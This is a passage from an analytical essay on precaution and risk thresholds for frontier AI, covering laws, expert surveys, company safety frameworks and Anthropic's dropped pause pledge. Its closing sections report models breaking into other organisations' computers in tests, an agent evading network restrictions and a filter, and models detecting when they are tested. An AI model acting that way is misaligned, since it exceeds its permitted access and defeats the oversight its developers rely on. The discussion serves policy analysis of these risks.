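The alarm was also partly correct. Regulators later confirmed that the vaccine could cause a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group on risk communication, compared the vaccine's benefits and harms for 100,000 people over 16 weeks of low infection. Among people in their sixties, vaccination would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care and cause 0.2 serious clotting cases. Among people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases. Britain then offered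 adults under 30 a different vaccine and kept giving AstraZeneca's to older people. This was a better precaution than pausing the vaccine for everyone. Under Hansen and Tickner's method, the original pause could count as a response to a real risk, but that wouldn't show that pausing was wise.

### What the two kinds of evidence leave out

The collections of cases and the economic studies are biased in opposite directions. *Late lessons* found delays because its cases were chosen from hazards that had proved real. The economic studies found costs of caution because deaths from cold weather and air pollution appear in statistics soon after a policy changes, whereas accidents that didn't happen do not.

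The German reactors show how little anyone can learn from the absence of an accident. Even at Raju's high rate, ten reactors running for six years have about a 3% chance of serious core damage, so there is about a 97% chance that closing them prevented no such accident in that time. The economists could not have estimated the risk of an accident from any amount of data on German power plants, so they had to take it from other research. Their method measures the cost of a precaution much better than its benefit.

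Together, the studies suggest that governments tend to react slowly to dangers that harm people gradually, such as asbestos, and quickly to dangers that frighten people suddenly, as in the reactor closures and the vaccine pause. This conclusion is tentative because researchers picked the cases on both sides. The pattern would explain why Steel and his critics can each find plenty of examples.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

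None of these studies includes a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation, and no human history could include human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Suppose a new technology kills everyone on half of 1,000 Earth-like planets within a century. Historians on the 500 surviving planets would all record that it had never caused an extinction on their planet. If it killed everyone on only 1% of the planets, historians on the other 990 would record the same.

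In "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases estimates from the historical record. On some ways of reasoning, survival can count as evidence. Someone who began the century thinking the two death rates equally likely, and who treated survival like any other observation, would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 34% by the end. That is still weak reassurance, and on either view one safe century can't show that a technology is safe.

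In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued from humans' roughly 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They also tested whether survivorship bias could explain the result, and thought it unlikely. Their limit covers asteroids and volcanoes, but no technology has a record anywhere near as long. Even if nuclear war had a 1% chance of starting each year, there would be about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

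Near misses add information because people survive to report them. A 2014 report from Chatham House, a London research institute, described 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Such incidents show which safeguards failed and which one held, but not how likely they were to lead to nuclear war. If each of the 13 had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one nuclear war was about 12%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 75%. Governments also keep many incidents secret, so the true number of near misses is probably higher.

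An absence of near misses can also mislead. If the alarming theory about the facility is true, its safety barriers all fail together, so the operator would see no partial failures before the accident.

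## Setting limits for frontier AI

Frontier AI has no accident record like that of nuclear reactors, so anyone setting a limit must rely on opinions about probability or find something else to measure. Lawmakers and companies have mostly measured what models can do. They still disagree about how dangerous a model may become before somebody stops it and who must show that it is safe enough.

### Death tolls and ceilings on probability

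California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

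Britain's HSE also set a threshold of 50 deaths, but specified a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk, which could mean a probability of one in ten or one in 10,000. The law can be this vague because it doesn't forbid any model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but they choose their own thresholds. Because the law's definition is limited to a "single incident", it also excludes most of the accumulative damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

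In "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed stating directly how much risk is too much. Aviation regulators already do this, expecting a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and her co-authors thought a ceiling on risk was more principled than a limit on capabilities, but harder to check. They therefore advised companies to choose a ceiling, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. They thought regulators should ultimately set the ceiling.

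Companies have mostly adopted only the second half of this advice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. The thresholds they later published mainly describe capabilities and seldom give a probability of harm. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a very advanced system before building it. He was following the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Compton's colleagues could calculate that chance from known physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating the chance of losing control.

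### What 272 experts estimated

A regulator without a theory or a record to rely on could ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

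The survey covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

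Without further measures, the average estimate for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without further measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
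| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

These figures include events that meet only the financial threshold of $100 billion, so they are not estimates of the chance of a million deaths. Single hurricanes have exceeded that threshold, and a million deaths, at the usual monetary value of a death, cost 100 times as much. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have had different harms in mind. They also report that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

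Adding up the figures doesn't give the overall risk either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the risks overlap, and some cause others, as when competition leads a company to release a dangerous model. If all 18 described the same few events, the overall chance might be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk.

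The estimates may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these experts rated only the dangers they study. In earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right. Their ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

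Even a large error in the experts' estimate might not matter to a regulator who uses a ceiling. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If the experts had overestimated it a hundredfold, the true chance would be about one in 5,000 a year. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, that would still be far above HSE's limit, which is one in 100 million a year when extended to that many deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. That is right for mass deaths, but much less clear for financial losses. A survey meant to inform a ceiling would need to ask about deaths and financial losses separately.

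### Why capabilities stand in for probabilities

The chance that somebody will misuse a model depends on several things, and testers can measure only some of them. For a weapon, a simple version is:

*yearly chance of an attack = attempts per year × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the attempt then succeeds*

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, the model's safeguards fail one time in 100, and a group that gets past them succeeds one time in 1,000. The chance of an attack is then about one in 10,000 a year. Testers can try to break the safeguards and study how much the model helps people with laboratory tasks, but they can't test how many groups will try. If 100 groups tried instead of ten, the chance would be ten times as high.

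A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, without a numerical estimate of risk. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must put strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

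The missing ceiling still affects how strong the safeguards should be. If a regulator sets a ceiling of one in a million a year and accepts the guesses above, the safeguards must fail no more than one time in 10,000. A company with no ceiling may call its safeguards "sufficient" when they fail one time in 100, and outsiders can't tell how much risk the company has accepted.

Tests give better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't, because when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right approach. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge. A company that waited for proof would have used weaker safeguards. The same threshold can therefore be precautionary or permissive, depending on what a company does when its tests are inconclusive.

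### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act began as a law regulating how AI is used. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how the Act sorts AI systems into tiers. The Act bans some systems, such as those used for social scoring, and requires checks before companies can sell systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring or policing. Most other systems face light rules or none. Fry objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the harm will be. An official who assigns such a system to a tier may appear to know more about its potential harm than she does.

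General-purpose models can be used for many tasks, from writing poems to finding flaws in a power grid's software, so the EU's AI Act has separate rules for them. All developers of these models must document how they work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the amount before training ends, and it is hard to dispute.

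A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers that must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The developer adds a safety margin for what its tests could have missed. It should continue to develop or sell the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

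The code recognises the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. But the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the AI Office reviews that decision. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Europe's rules thus combine precautionary wording with mostly risk-management methods, much as the Commission's 2000 Communication did.

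### A ceiling on general ability

A capability threshold works only if somebody has thought of the capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that doesn't have this requirement. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it has not seen. If *q* is the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next, then:

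*log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) ÷ n*

A lower figure means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI observed while its own figure fell. The middle column shows each figure as a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reported |
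|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | OpenAI expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

Pachocki said it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at each level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

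A capability threshold deals with uncertainty, as distinct from risk or ignorance, because the danger has been identified but has no reliable probability. Pachocki's limit is meant for ignorance, because it would stop developers at a point where they expect surprises, without requiring anyone to describe those surprises first. This makes it one of the most precautionary proposals from any AI company, although it restricts each new step instead of banning the technology.

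Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki listed several himself. Developers test their models on different texts, so their figures aren't comparable. Reasoning for longer can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its internal computer code, which outsiders can't use to check them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commenter from METR, a research group that tests AI models, who prefers it to counting computation because developers now make much of their progress by using computation more efficiently. This criticism of counting computation applies to the EU's trigger and to SB 53, which also defines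 frontier models by the computation used to train them.

A week later, OpenAI's leaders went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can surpass humans. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal relies on agreement among companies. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

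### Who has to show what

Any of these limits can be strict or lenient depending on the burden of proof. In the case of the hypothetical facility, the company gets its licence if the regulator must show that the alarming theory is probably true, but not if the company must show that the theory is almost certainly false.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in October 2025, would place a heavy burden on developers. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement doesn't define consensus, and the public could refuse a system that every scientist trusted. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg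 Casar introduced a stricter bill in Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

A less absolute way to put the burden on the developer is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. In "Affirmative Safety" (2024), Akash Wasil and five co-authors proposed requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator.

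A developer that needs a safety case before training has no model to test yet, so it has to predict the model's abilities, which OpenAI says it has often failed to do. The developer could instead rely on containment, arguing that even a dangerous model couldn't be stolen or escape the secure computers used to train it. Biologists used much the same reasoning at Asilomar.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these and voluntary limits. In June 2026, he called for mandatory tests of models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, expanded this into a fuller outline for a law. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next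 AI model to January* reports that government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block their training or release if the risks were unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Models above certain capability thresholds would also need matching safety improvements before anyone could train or deploy them.

Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in research to improve its successors. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try on its own about 26. These limits would matter most if AI sped up research so much that new generations could otherwise arrive every few weeks. They would do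 little to slow companies that now take months to develop each model, which supports the complaint by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI that progress could still accelerate dramatically. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many slightly better models, a problem that also arises when regulators judge only added risk.

Amodei denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of examples like the facility, whose odds change only if somebody adds a containment building, and a good argument for limits that reward safer conduct. But it doesn't show that careful conduct makes the danger small enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He also asks who would audit the risk reports, and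 notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy.

Other critics question Anthropic's credibility as an advocate for limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject by pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the November proposals but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have done something very different. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Under that standard, a regulator would need strong evidence of a particular disaster, probably more evidence than the judges in *Ethyl* required for lead.

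The White House puts the burden of proof on those who want limits. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has played down wider concerns about AI and warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Mathur puts the usual American lead at six to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by a full 90 days, two to four waits would use up that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei proposes stopping sales of advanced chips to China, which he thinks would preserve enough of the lead for companies to be careful. This depends on how well the controls work, but it shows that speed isn't the only way to avoid losing to China.

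| Position | What somebody must show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | The ban stays |
| Safety case before training | The developer shows that risk is below a set ceiling | No training |
| Pachocki's common limit | Developers reach a milestone in monitoring | They stop at the limit |
| Amodei's power to block | The regulator finds the risk unacceptable | Depends on how the law defines "unacceptable" |
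| SB 53 | The developer publishes its methods and follows them | The developer decides |
| White House | Supporters of limits show that they are worth the lost progress | Development continues |

### Delay and the lives it might cost

Some opponents of limits think that caution would kill people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he listed the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful argument in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something that advanced medicine might prevent. He favours moving quickly to the point where such a system is possible, then perhaps pausing briefly to make it safer.

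If advanced AI would prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a 90-day delay would result in about 150,000 additional deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 53,000. At the 1% chance of extinction Jones assumes in his baseline, the delay would need to remove only about one five-hundredth of the risk. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would need to remove nearly a tenth of that risk.

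This calculation supports short delays with a clear purpose better than long delays that lack one. Its future medical benefits are as speculative as the dangers, so critics who dismiss estimates of extinction risk as speculative can't treat the lost cures as certain. Bostrom's comparison with surgery also has a weakness, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of superintelligence. Hansson's objection to imposing risks on people without their consent therefore applies to the whole world.

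### The evidence dilemma

AI can improve so quickly that governments must decide whether to act on a danger before there is much evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for clear evidence, a new ability may appear too suddenly for them to respond.

One response to the dilemma is to agree beforehand on what to do. The 2025 edition mentions early-warning systems that trigger protective measures when new evidence appears, which is a form of adaptive management. It also mentions rules that shift the burden of proof by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence should trigger a measure or count as showing safety, so the dilemma remains, but both approaches let people decide this before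 there is a profitable model to defend.

In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did with tobacco, and that AI companies control much of the evidence. They therefore recommend that governments begin with rules that produce information, such as registering models, reporting incidents and giving independent researchers access. These rules cost relatively little if the fears prove unfounded, and similar rules would have helped with asbestos.

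Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base restrictive policies on estimates of catastrophic risk. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. They prefer measures that help whatever happens, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. This approach is sensible for dangers that such defences can contain. It gives less protection if AI research speeds up as much as Pachocki and Amodei expect, because the defences might not be ready in time.

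The evidence about AI may also get worse while governments wait. The report's 2026 edition notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects this to continue and current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable. If he is right, a government that waits while companies train more capable models will have weaker evidence about a greater danger. Limiting capabilities while researchers improve their tests would give it a better chance of getting the evidence it needs. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that regulators can yet judge models individually. In an essay reported by Common Dreams, they warn that official approval could therefore make dangerous development look safe.

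## Whether AI companies stop when their own limits are reached

Few laws yet specify when a frontier developer must stop, so developers mostly decide for themselves. Their published safety frameworks are a self-regulated form of adaptive management. Companies have stopped work several times since 2025, usually for a few weeks, and mostly because something had gone wrong or their leaders were worried. They rarely stopped because a model had reached a threshold set in advance. Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop, but withdrew it in February 2026, before it had ever faced a long pause.

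### The promise of 2023

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated warning sign appears. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such a promise settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy is aimed at large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model (Anthropic, 2023).

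Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on American safety standards for biology laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, a level 2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Each level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft than the last. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

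Anthropic's policy had most of the steps that a regulator would want for the hypothetical facility: an indicator (tests for dangerous abilities), a trigger, a planned response and a regular schedule for retesting. But it had no outside enforcer. The company's chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" could propose changes, and its board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

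In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also point out an exception in a footnote to the policy. In the policy's first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

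Anthropic kept to its policy in a small test in February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week the team decided that the model was less powerful than feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful. When Claude Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards three months later, Anthropic had them ready, so it didn't have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

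### Thresholds that moved

Some of Anthropic's later revisions were ordinary corrections. In October 2024 it extended the longest gap allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions, in which it admits that one round of tests in the first year was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026).

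Other revisions came shortly before a rule would have become inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to prepare tests for the next level, saying that abilities don't fall neatly into levels. It released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards that May. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a spokesperson who, when asked about this, called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined thresholds for level 4, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it also decided that level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees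 could steal a model.

A similar change followed in 2026. Anthropic had promised to write a detailed safety argument once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said the ability was becoming hard to rule out. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped its promise of a safety argument.

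These revisions don't prove bad faith, since a company that learns from experience should change its rules. But Anthropic relaxed some of its rules while its tests were becoming less able to show that its models were safe, whereas the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments gave reassuring results.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended, and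 warnings that arrive that late are of little use in adaptive management.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once a model reached an important threshold, but they mostly hadn't. It expected to need some safeguards later that no single company could put in place alone. RAND says that meeting its highest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

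Anthropic's main argument for the change, made in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

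Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads the race and 4% if a careless rival leads. By pausing, the careful company can cut its own figure to 1%, but it has a chance *q* of losing the lead. The risk after a pause is then:

*risk = (1 − q) × 1% + q × 4%*

This is below 2% if *q* is less than one in three. A short pause by a company that is several months ahead probably meets that condition, while a long pause in a close race may not. The result also depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival is just as careful as the company, its risk is also 2%, and a pause reduces the overall risk unless the company is certain to lose the lead. Every company in a race is tempted to overrate its own carefulness, and a company that does so will therefore pause too seldom.

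### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it promises to keep its level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It only recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security, of the kind that might stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

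The July 2026 text still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or one that appears when automation has doubled the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
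- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Uncertainty led to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but these conditions give Anthropic no duty to wait if it can't tell how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are. The first condition will seldom be met if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a single secretive competitor is enough to prevent the second from being met. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time, which an if-then commitment is supposed to avoid.

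### Whether it broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, expected it to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. In the discussion of his post, one critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Karnofsky answered that he had always written about exceptions for cases where rivals did not cooperate, and that he had expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He also thought political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he once hoped.

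Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. That seems fair, judged by what people had reason to believe the commitments were. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote.

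Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They also think a pause would have shown governments that a company took the danger seriously, while a report that calls the risk too high and then defends going ahead would have much less effect. But the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would have been very expensive. They conclude that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise nobody will follow.

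Their conclusion is reasonable as advice to Anthropic. But it is discouraging for anyone who hoped that voluntary promises would hold under competition, because it assumes that one of the companies most committed to safety would not have kept this promise.

### Seven times a company stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of the stops on record came in the next five months. In each case the company decided to stop without an order from a regulator.

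| Company and date | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Fear that a model was near a weapons threshold | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | Threshold |
| OpenAI, early August 2026 | A model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Internal work on the model without stronger controls | No fixed period | Threshold |
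| OpenAI, August 2026 | The July break-in | Some training before release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Harm |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The July disclosures | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Harm |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent evaded network restrictions during training | Other training, testing and use of its best models with tools | No end date given | Harm or near miss |
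| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given | Precaution |
| Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |

The two threshold cases come closest to what the frameworks promised. In both, the company acted because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, which is a precautionary way to use one. But neither case led to a long halt. Anthropic's tests cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, and two days later began a limited release without the model's strongest cyber abilities. The framework allows this because it requires safeguards at that level, not a halt. The record therefore contains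 no case in which a company found that a model had crossed a threshold, lacked the required safeguards, and stopped until it had built them.

The stops in the middle of the table show that a company can halt expensive work within weeks of an accident. In "Path to Astra" (2026), OpenAI describes the two-week pause and the longer hold on its largest run. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules, which suggests the old ones had not covered what happened. Anthropic described its own pause of training environments in a post on 31 August.

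Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was learning from errors. That may be acceptable when the victims can repair their computers, although they never agreed to take part, but it is a poor way to learn about a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

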